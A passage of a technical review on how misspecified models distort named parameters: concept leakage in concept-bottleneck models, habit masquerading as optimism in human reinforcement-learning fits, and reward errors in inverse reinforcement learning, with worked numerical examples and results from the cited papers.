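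*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. It calls leakage "benign" if the extra information is enough to make up for the missing concepts and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, training adds an intervention loss, which is the error in the predicted class after every concept is set to its true value.

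The test used only 22 concepts for the birds, and the side channel had 500 unnamed units. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two non-leaking models with different random starts. When the model was trained without the intervention loss, only 2.0 matched.

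These results are good evidence that a side channel need not corrupt the named scores. The prediction is still not transparent, because the gain of 26 percentage points comes from units that nobody can name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also explains only part of what determines the class, and is less accurate. The same paper compares this with work on language models, in which researchers look for internal features that each respond to a single concept and then change them to steer the output.

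Another of its experiments shows a limit of interventions as a test. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no loss for predicting concepts. Correcting the chosen units improved the network's predictions, yet the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, compared with about 0.94 in the bottleneck models. The second stage had learned to use corrected values properly, although the uncorrected values were mediocre measures of the concepts. A score therefore needs to pass both the accuracy test and the intervention test before its name is credible.

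### Correcting only some concepts

A person checking a model will rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a partial correction can do arbitrarily great harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions. This happens because correcting a score leaves the side channel unchanged. Suppose a model adds a bone-spur score to a side-channel value to predict an arthritis grade, and the correct grade is 3. If the model predicts a spur score of 1 when it should be 2, a side-channel value of 2 still gives the right grade. Correcting the spur score then raises the grade to 4. The simple machine's efficiency and discrepancy could offset each other in the same way.

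Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without an intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts made the predictions worse on average. Adding the loss fixed this, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than it did with no corrections. Also penalizing any single correction that increases the error reduced that share to 51.4%.

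The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in the error, however small. With the intervention loss alone, the average loss rose by at most 0.0054 during correction, about a quarter of the increase that full correction caused without the intervention loss. Adding the further penalty reduced this maximum to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, but the squared error of the concept scores was 10% higher with the intervention loss alone than with neither addition, and 4% higher with both.

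## Learning rates in models of human choice: habit mistaken for optimism

A person's learning rate can't be compared with a label, as a concept score can, because nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists infer it by fitting a reinforcement-learning model to the person's choices. If the model has no term for the habit of repeating past choices, the fitted learning rates absorb that habit, and someone who merely repeats choices can look optimistic.

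### Values, surprises and choices

In a typical experiment, a person chooses again and again between two symbols. Each wins or loses points with some probability, and the person has to find out by trial and error which is better. The model assumes that people want points (inferring what a person wants from behaviour is a separate problem) and that they keep a value Q for each symbol. After a choice with outcome R, the value of the chosen symbol becomes

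Q + α · (R − Q).

The difference R − Q is the prediction error, or surprise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest outcome. The probability of choosing symbol A over symbol B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

Here β is the inverse temperature. When it is high, the person nearly always chooses the symbol with the higher value, and when it is zero, the person chooses at random. Its reciprocal, the temperature, measures decision noise.

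Many studies fit two learning rates, α⁺ for good surprises and α⁻ for bad ones. If α⁺ is larger, the person overvalues the options they choose, which researchers call a positivity bias. Some experiments also show people the outcome of the option they didn't choose. In these experiments, people have a confirmation bias if they learn more from outcomes that favour their choice, whether a win for the chosen option or a loss for the other. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* argues that this asymmetry appears across contexts and species and leads to over-optimistic expectations.

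### How a habit changes the learning rates

To include habit, modellers give each option a choice trace C, which records how often and how recently the person chose it. After every choice, the chosen option's trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace moves the same fraction towards 0. Outcomes play no part. The rule for choosing becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B))),

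where φ is the strength of the habit.

Suppose a person learns equally from good and bad surprises, with α = 0.5, β = 2, τ = 0.5 and φ = 1.5. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and all values and traces start at zero. The person chooses A and wins, so Q_A and C_A both rise to 0.5. A's two terms add up to 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, which gives an 85% chance of choosing A again. If A then loses, Q_A falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.25, but the trace rises to 0.75. The total is now −0.5 + 1.125 = 0.625, so the person still has a 65% chance of choosing A, even though A's learned value is lower than B's.

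| Outcomes of choosing A so far | Q_A | C_A | Chance of choosing A again | Chance without the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 73% |
| Loss | −0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 27% |
| Win, then loss | −0.25 | 0.75 | 65% | 38% |

Now an analyst fits the model with two learning rates and no habit, keeping β at 2. To get an 85% chance of repeating a choice after a win, 2α⁺ must equal 1.75, so α⁺ is 0.875. To get a 44% chance after a loss, 2α⁻ must equal 0.25, so α⁻ is 0.125. The person seems to learn seven times as much from a win as from a loss. Changing β doesn't help, because it multiplies both rates and their ratio stays at seven. Without a habit term, the model can produce this much repetition only by raising values a lot after wins and lowering them only a little after losses.

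The third history implies a different α⁻. With α⁺ at 0.875, a 65% chance after a win and a loss requires an α⁻ of 0.30. Both values of α⁻ are well below the true 0.5, but they differ, whereas a real asymmetry would give the same α⁻ after every history. With enough choices, an analyst can therefore tell habit from asymmetric learning if the model includes both.

### Simulations and first reanalyses

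Katahira showed in 2018 that fitting two learning rates to simulated people with a habit produces a false asymmetry between the rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, repeated the result and found that a real asymmetry can also be mistaken for a habit. They simulated people with no habit and learning rates of 0.5 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones. Fitting a model with a single learning rate and a habit term to these people's choices falsely showed a habit. When the two rates were swapped, the fit falsely showed a tendency to switch. A hybrid model with two learning rates and a habit term recovered the right explanation in each case.

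They then fitted real choices in three ways: with no habit term, with a term for only the most recent choice, and with a trace that fades gradually over many choices. The table gives the t statistic for α⁺ − α⁻, the average difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant.

| Data (outcome shown for the chosen option only) | People | No habit term | Last choice only | Gradual trace |
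|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugawara and Katahira's web experiment | 143 | 4.70 | 2.26 | −0.54 |
| Palminteri and colleagues, 2017 | 20 | 2.36 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Niv and colleagues, 2012 | 16 | −3.07 | −3.06 | −2.84 |

In the web experiment, the apparent optimism disappeared once the model included a gradual habit. The middle column helps explain why earlier researchers had missed this. Palminteri and colleagues had found that their model fitted better than one that included repetition, but that rival model took account of only the most recent choice, so the learning rates could still absorb the influence of older choices.

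A sample of 20 is too small for a non-significant result to rule out a modest bias, and the other two rows also limit the conclusion. In a second experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, a different group of 20 people also saw the outcomes of the options they hadn't chosen. Their estimated confirmation bias was much smaller under the hybrid model but still significant. In Niv and colleagues' data, people learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and adding a habit to the model barely changed this. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the results may differ because Niv and colleagues' experiment included forced choices, which may weaken habits, or because its options differed in risk.

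### How much of the bias survives

Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). It covers 363 people and 126,192 trials in nine experiments from four papers, including work by critics of the bias. Adding a gradual habit to the model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in all of them taken together.

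That conclusion depends on the hybrid model separating the two processes cleanly. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) tested this on the same four studies, which they count as ten experiments. They fitted each participant with a model that had a habit but only one learning rate, then used the fitted model to simulate 1,001 data sets per participant. None of the simulated participants had a learning bias, but fitting the hybrid model to their data still produced one in nearly every experiment.

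The hybrid model contains the process that generated the data, so it is not misspecified here, but a few hundred choices are too few to separate two processes with such similar effects. In one common design, the false bias stayed detectable until a simulated person had made about 7,000 choices, while most of these experiments use 200 to 400. The usual fitting method made the problem worse because it places a prior centred on zero on the habit's strength. This pulls the estimate down, and some of the repetition is then attributed to the learning rates. With that prior, separating the two processes cleanly would take around 100,000 choices.

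Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the estimated bias with the false bias that habit alone would produce in the same experiment, rather than with zero. They fitted without the prior and found a significant difference between the learning rates in five of the ten experiments, compared with six under the earlier method. When they divided the difference by the sum of the two rates, another common measure, the count fell from eight to four. Across all ten experiments, the bias remained clearly significant on both measures, at roughly 0.1 for the simple difference.

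Habit accounts for a good deal of the asymmetry that earlier studies reported, but some asymmetry seems to be real. The average is a poor guide to any one person, and clinical studies often compare individuals or groups. Some researchers have reported that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. Vidal-Perez and colleagues point out that if these patients simply have stronger habits, even the hybrid model would estimate a larger learning bias for them.

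A better experiment could separate confirmation bias from habit more directly. Some proposed behavioural signs of confirmation bias, such as slow adjustment when the better option changes, also appear in simulated people who only have a habit. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task with two good options and two poor ones. In each pair, one option's payouts vary much more than the other's. People first choose between good and poor options and see both outcomes. They then choose between the two good options, and between the two poor ones, without feedback. Someone with a confirmation bias will have given extra weight to the best results of the good options and the worst results of the poor ones, so they should prefer the variable good option and the steady poor one. Someone with only a habit should have no preference, because they will have chosen the paired options about equally often.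 Someone with a taste for risk should prefer the variable option in both pairs. So far the evidence for this design comes from simulations.

### What parameter recovery can show

Before interpreting fitted parameters, modellers usually test parameter recovery. They simulate choices from the model using known parameter values, fit the same model to those choices and compare the estimates with the true values. If the two disagree, the experiment cannot determine the parameters even when the model is right. In Sugawara and Katahira's test of their models, true and recovered values correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 when people saw one outcome, and at 0.75 to 0.95 when they saw both.

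The check tests identifiability but cannot detect misspecification, because the simulated people follow the model by construction. If an analyst ran it on the model with two learning rates and no habit, the simulated people would have no habits, and with enough trials the analyst would recover their learning rates well. Fitting the same model to a real person's choices would still make habit look like optimism. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted incomplete learning models to simulated choices and found that the models could pass many standard tests of fit while giving biased parameters. They consider the problem worst when nobody knows what the model omits, because comparing models cannot then reveal it.

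High correlations can also hide a systematic error in the estimates even when the model is correct, as they could hide a wrong amount of soil water in the river models. If every estimate of α⁺ − α⁻ were 0.03 too high, a group with no bias would appear to have one. A more demanding check is to simulate data from a rival explanation and fit the model of interest to them, as both Katahira and Vidal-Perez did, but the analyst has to think of the rival first.

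### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate describes a person, it should be similar when that person does a different task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues tested this with three learning tasks, using data from 247 people aged 8 to 30.

In the first task, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In the second, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, people learned which key to press for each picture, and a correct answer always earned a reward. The researchers chose the best-fitting model for each task separately. The table gives the average estimates.

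| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for good outcomes | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate for bad outcomes | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Decision noise (temperature) | 0.095 | 0.33 | on another scale |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | not in model | 0.19 |

No parameter kept the same value across tasks, and the values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. But people who made noisier choices in the butterfly task tended to make noisier choices in each of the other two, and people with higher learning rates for good outcomes in that task tended to have higher ones in the others. These correlations were weak, and neither parameter was correlated between the boxes and the keys, the two least similar tasks. Forgetting rates were not correlated between any of the tasks.

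The learning rate for bad outcomes was the least consistent between tasks. It fell during childhood in the box task, with a low point at around 13 to 15, but rose into early adulthood in the key task. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to what a loss means in each task. A loss in the key task always shows that the answer was wrong, so learning quickly from it helps. In the box task the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so a person does better by not reacting too strongly to one loss. A high rate was associated with switching after losses in both tasks, so the parameter described similar behaviour, but it did not measure a fixed trait of the person.

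To rule out poor estimation, the researchers simulated people who had the same parameters in all three tasks and fitted them in the same way. Every parameter then carried over between tasks, and most of the correlations were significantly lower among real people than among simulated ones. This is a form of parameter recovery, so it assumes that the three models are right. Only the box model includes a habit. In the butterfly model, people learn nothing from bad outcomes, and leaving out a habit would lower the estimate of how much they learn from them. Eckstein and colleagues compared many models before choosing this one, which makes that explanation less likely, but they accept that such an omission could explain some of the inconsistency.

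### Searching for what the models omit

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to look for unidentified processes missing from a learning model. It replaced parts of the model with networks, as in the grey-box models of ecosystems, and tested which parts the model needed. On a large set of human choices, the successful models had separate, flexible memories that kept a detailed record of past events. The standard model compresses the past into one slowly changing value per option. If people remember more than that, adding a choice trace corrects only one of several omissions, and the others may still distort the fitted learning rates.

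The missing process may also depend on the task. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* studies people and other primates in tasks where the better option changes. The most accurate model replaced the standard update with a network that also received information about the context and updated values differently depending on it. A fixed learning rate fitted to this behaviour would be an average over those contexts.

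A network can show that a model is missing something without identifying what it is. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, instead had a language model write candidate models as short programs, which they fitted to people's choices and improved over many rounds. In one data set, 386 people chose among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, the standard model with two learning rates scored 76.1, while searches that began from a minimal model averaged 70.6.

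The best model found for this task has a single learning rate, and the values of unchosen options fade over time. In this model, people whom the standard model would describe as more or less optimistic differ in how quickly they forget. A better score alone would be weak evidence for this model. On a different task, removing the program's safeguards improved the average score from 221 to 158 (lower is better), probably because some candidate models broke basic rules, for example by using the choice they were supposed to predict.

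The forgetting account makes a new prediction, which Kwon and colleagues say experimenters could test: after the best option changes, people should be slower to choose the new one the longer they have gone without choosing it. But an option's choice trace also fades while it goes unchosen, so habit could produce the same delay. Kwon and colleagues' standard model had no habit term, and an experiment would need to separate forgetting from habit as well as from optimism.

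## Rewards inferred from behaviour: errors about the person turned into values

Analysts using the learning models of the previous section assume that people want points and infer how they pursue them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst instead assumes how people turn wants into actions, and infers what they want from what they do. The named parameter is the reward function, which nobody can observe directly. If the analyst's assumption is wrong, the error distorts the fitted reward, and impatience or ignorance can look like a preference.

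This matters to anyone who wants to know what people value, though it may not matter to an engineer who wants a car to copy an expert driver, because any reward that produces good driving is good enough. Steinhardt and Evans examined the problem in 2017 because Stuart Russell and others had proposed the method as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Economists call similar work dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the two fields together.

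### Three behavioural models

The method describes a person's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The person values a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total reward for someone who takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

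A behavioural model is an assumption about how the policy depends on the reward function. The analyst runs it backwards, from the policy to the reward. Three are common:

- Optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest Q.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). This is the choice rule from the learning experiments, with long-run values in place of learned ones.
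- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is in each state.

For a single choice, the last two models agree if β = 1/α. Over a series of choices they differ, because a Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if all later actions will be perfect, while the third model accounts for randomness in later actions.

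### A wrong discount with a perfect fit

Suppose a person chooses between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 later. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount of 0.6, so the log-odds of waiting are

0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1,

and the person waits 27% of the time. An analyst knows that the immediate reward is worth 10 but has to infer the later reward r, and assumes a discount of 0.9. With enough data, the analyst finds the r for which 0.9r − 10 = −1, which is 10. The fitted model predicts that the person will wait 27% of the time, exactly as observed, so no check on these choices can reveal the error. The reward has absorbed the person's impatience.

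The error shows when someone removes the delay. The analyst then predicts log-odds of 10 − 10 = 0, which means indifference. The true log-odds are 15 − 10 = 5, so the person takes the larger reward 99% of the time.

Choices at a second delay would help reveal the error. If the delay is twice as long, the person waits 1% of the time (log-odds of 0.6² × 15 − 10 = −4.6), while the analyst predicts 13% (0.9² × 10 − 10 = −1.9). An analyst who estimated both parameters together from choices at both delays would recover a discount of 0.6 and a reward of 15.

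That remedy works only if the analyst assumes the right form of discounting. Researchers often model people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom a reward r after a delay D is worth r/(1 + kD). If k is 2/3, the reward of 15 is still worth 9 after one period, but it is worth 6.43 after two periods instead of 5.4. An analyst who fits a constant discount to these two values gets a discount of 0.71 and a reward of 12.6, which is again a perfect fit with too low a reward.

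### Why good predictions are not enough

Steinhardt and Evans argue that the problem is general, because fitting favours whichever model best predicts the observed actions. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but a small mistake about the person's plan might bring its accuracy below 99%, and the analyst would then prefer the wrong model. If a short cut to the goal appeared, the wrong model would predict that the person keeps doing the boring work.

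Errors about a person's beliefs have the same effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who wrongly assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walking.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated the inference for Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One model assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After Alice had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, the estimate returned almost to its starting value, because the model could explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to the conclusion that Alice didn't care.

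The right account of a person's goals may not be the one that best predicts their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right account to predict better eventually, since it should capture more of the details. But they give a counterexample from the history of language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted the next word better than models built on grammar.

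Steinhardt notes in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days and a shop's records leave out the temperature, the fitted model may attribute the effect to another variable that varies with the weather. It may also make the drinks' utilities more similar, so that noise can account for the variation. Steinhardt suggests judging a latent quantity by its predictions in many changed situations, including ones that never occurred, which would expose the discount of 0.9 as wrong.

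It would not catch every error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, an addicted smoker who would go on smoking in a wide range of circumstances, even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in all of them. People who reject that theory rely on what they know about addiction, and an analyst would have to put such knowledge into the model.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

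Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The analyst knows the whole policy p(R), but not R or p. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, for example one that ignores the reward and always does what the person does. More observations don't help, because the analyst already knows the whole policy. Takeishi and Kalousis's result for grey-box models has the same structure, with a flexible network in place of the planner.

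Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
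| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each takes little more to describe than the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward also makes a program only slightly longer. "Wants to be healthy and plans fairly well" is therefore about as simple as "wants to be ill and plans fairly badly", and the two predict the same behaviour.

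The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, since it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

The result rules out inferring rewards from behaviour and simplicity alone, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it leaves room for inference that also uses modest assumptions about people. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want is enough to exclude the person who wants to be ill, though it would not settle a case like Bob's.

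### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the true reward in some of the tasks. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations.

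The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose noisily. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator, a network trained to imitate an optimal planner earned 67% of the maximum reward, and one trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner earned 80%. Networks that learned the planner earned 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when they started out close to optimal.

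But a network is only an approximate planner. For an unbiased demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning biases, and their results support this for demonstrators without noise. For some noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner earned only 9%, so a learned planner was much safer.

They also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids that had the same rewards but different walls. The table gives the results for the unbiased demonstrator.

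| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network imitating an optimal planner | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row made the best predictions but found an almost useless reward. The best reward came from the method with the worst predictions. Accuracy is hard to interpret in these grids because several actions are often equally good. Still, an analyst who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the last row, even though the predictions were for new surroundings.

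*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the planner, using examples of behaviour whose rewards are known. The examples have to come from people with biases similar to those of the people being studied. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning a task. Earlier methods that allow for mistakes assume a fixed policy, which does not suit someone who makes fewer mistakes with practice.

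A bias can even be useful if the analyst knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so the analyst learns nothing about them from this choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the analyst can tell which reward is larger.

### Which errors each model tolerates

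Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which errors in an assumed behavioural model are harmless, for the three common models. Let f be the assumed relation between rewards and policies, and g the real one. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The error is harmless if every such R̂ is equivalent to R.

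They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R̂ and R to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided that every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β only |
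| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The Boltzmann model is much more tolerant than an assumption of optimality, but many biases break its condition that the best action is the most likely one. In the example, with a discount of 0.9, waiting for the 15 would be the best action, because 0.9 × 15 is 13.5, which is more than 10. But the person usually takes the 10.

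A wrong β is harmless if all the rewards can be rescaled to compensate. If the true β is 1 and the analyst assumes 0.5, doubling every reward gives the same behaviour and the same ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact when learning rewards for new environments, treating an expert whose level of randomness is unexpected as one with a rescaled reward. But if the analyst fixes the immediate reward at 10 and assumes a β of 0.5, the later reward comes out at 13.3 instead of 15, even with the right discount.

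None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount or in the probabilities that actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate call the sensitivity to the discount surprising, since analysts often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily.

### How a small error can reverse a preference

Suppose a traveller can go straight to a town, for a reward of 8, or stop at a lake on the way. The stop is worth 0, and arriving in the town one step later is worth 10. With a discount of 0.91, the lake route is worth 9.1 and the traveller prefers it, with log-odds of 1.1. An analyst who knows the value of the direct route assumes a discount of 0.9. Any rewards a for the stop and b for the arrival fit the traveller's choices if a + 0.9b = 9.1.

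| Reward for the stop | Reward for arriving | Value at a discount of 0.9 | Value at a discount of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.11 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 900 | −989.89 | 9.1 | −0.8 |

Both rows fit perfectly. At the true discount, the second row makes the lake route much worse than the direct one, although the traveller prefers the lake route. If the analyst had assumed a discount of 0.91, every reward that fitted would have given the lake route a value of 9.1. Moving reward between steps in this way, so that the discounted total stays the same, is called potential shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar three-state example.

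That paper replaces equivalence with a distance between rewards. Calculating the distance involves removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping, and then measuring what remains. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have almost nothing in common. A small distance also limits how much anyone can lose by acting on the wrong reward. A model is ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

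For a wrong discount, they prove that the three models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two discounts are. The same holds for errors about the effects of actions. Suppose a move to the right goes straight a third of the time and slips diagonally otherwise. A reward of 1 for every rightward move averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for slipping. On slippery ground, a person behaves identically under both rewards, but on firm ground the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

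Another theorem shows that a tiny change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward almost to the opposite of the true one. It covers every behavioural model in which a slight change of reward causes only a slight change of behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. For example, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one preference for the other. Excluding small rewards does not solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without changing the behaviour.

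### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a similar worst case. They prove that when actions vary continuously, for any data set there is a person whose policy is very close to the assumed one but whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong. The proof constructs a person who overvalues exactly the actions in the data, and they consider such a person unlikely.

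They then prove a bound. If θ is the true value of the reward's parameters and θ̂ the inferred value,

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's policy to the assumed one, averaged over the states the person visits. The squared error is therefore at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. For a wrong discount, D is itself at most proportional to the size of the mistake.

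The bound requires that a single reward fits best and that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. The second condition roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it must not become attractive again later. Hong and colleagues show that a simple task can violate this condition. In a grid of nine squares, going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

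The bound can also be too loose to help. In the example of 10 now and 15 later, with candidate rewards between 10 and 15, D is about 2.0 and c is about 0.006. The bound on the error is then 25, while the actual error is 5, the full width of the candidate range. The constant c is small because the curvature is almost zero when a choice is nearly certain.

The experiments are more informative than the bound. In three grids, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter there was the pad's position.

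Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A network learned to imitate them, and the analyst's model mixed this imitation with a nearly optimal player. As the share of the imitation rose, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but each increase moved the analyst's model directly towards the correct model of the players. Improvements in practice, such as adding one bias while leaving out another, may not do this.

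The two sets of results are compatible because they allow different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward and ask for a guarantee that covers all of them, so one bad case breaks it. Hong and colleagues inferred a single number in each experiment and assumed the rest of the reward was known. In the traveller's example, if the analyst knows that the stop at the lake is worth 0, only the first row of the table remains, and a discount error of about 1% causes a reward error of about 1%.

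Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters, which can be small even for rewards with opposite rankings, and that a unique best fit is rare in practice. They also acknowledge that their own analysis is worst-case and that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results. But the restriction has to be true. If the traveller enjoys the lake and the stop is worth 3, an analyst who fixes its value at 0 will infer a reward of 13.4 for arriving instead of the true 10.

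Data from several environments can partly replace a restriction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the effects of actions differ enough between the original ones, even when the data don't determine the reward completely.

### Options the person did not have

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in bright packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

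In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing c from a set of options C is

exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)), summed over every c′ in C.

The sum is taken over the options the shopper is assumed to have had. If the shopper saw only one pack, the probability of choosing it was 1 whatever the reward, so the purchase provides no information about the reward. Including an unseen pack in the sum makes the purchase count as evidence against that pack.

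Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. They gave the person and the robot different sets of possible routes and measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
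|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than the person had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| More than the person had | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows cancel out. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. The average regret is therefore zero when both directions are equally likely. A wrong assumption can help if it happens to make the robot more confident of the true reward.

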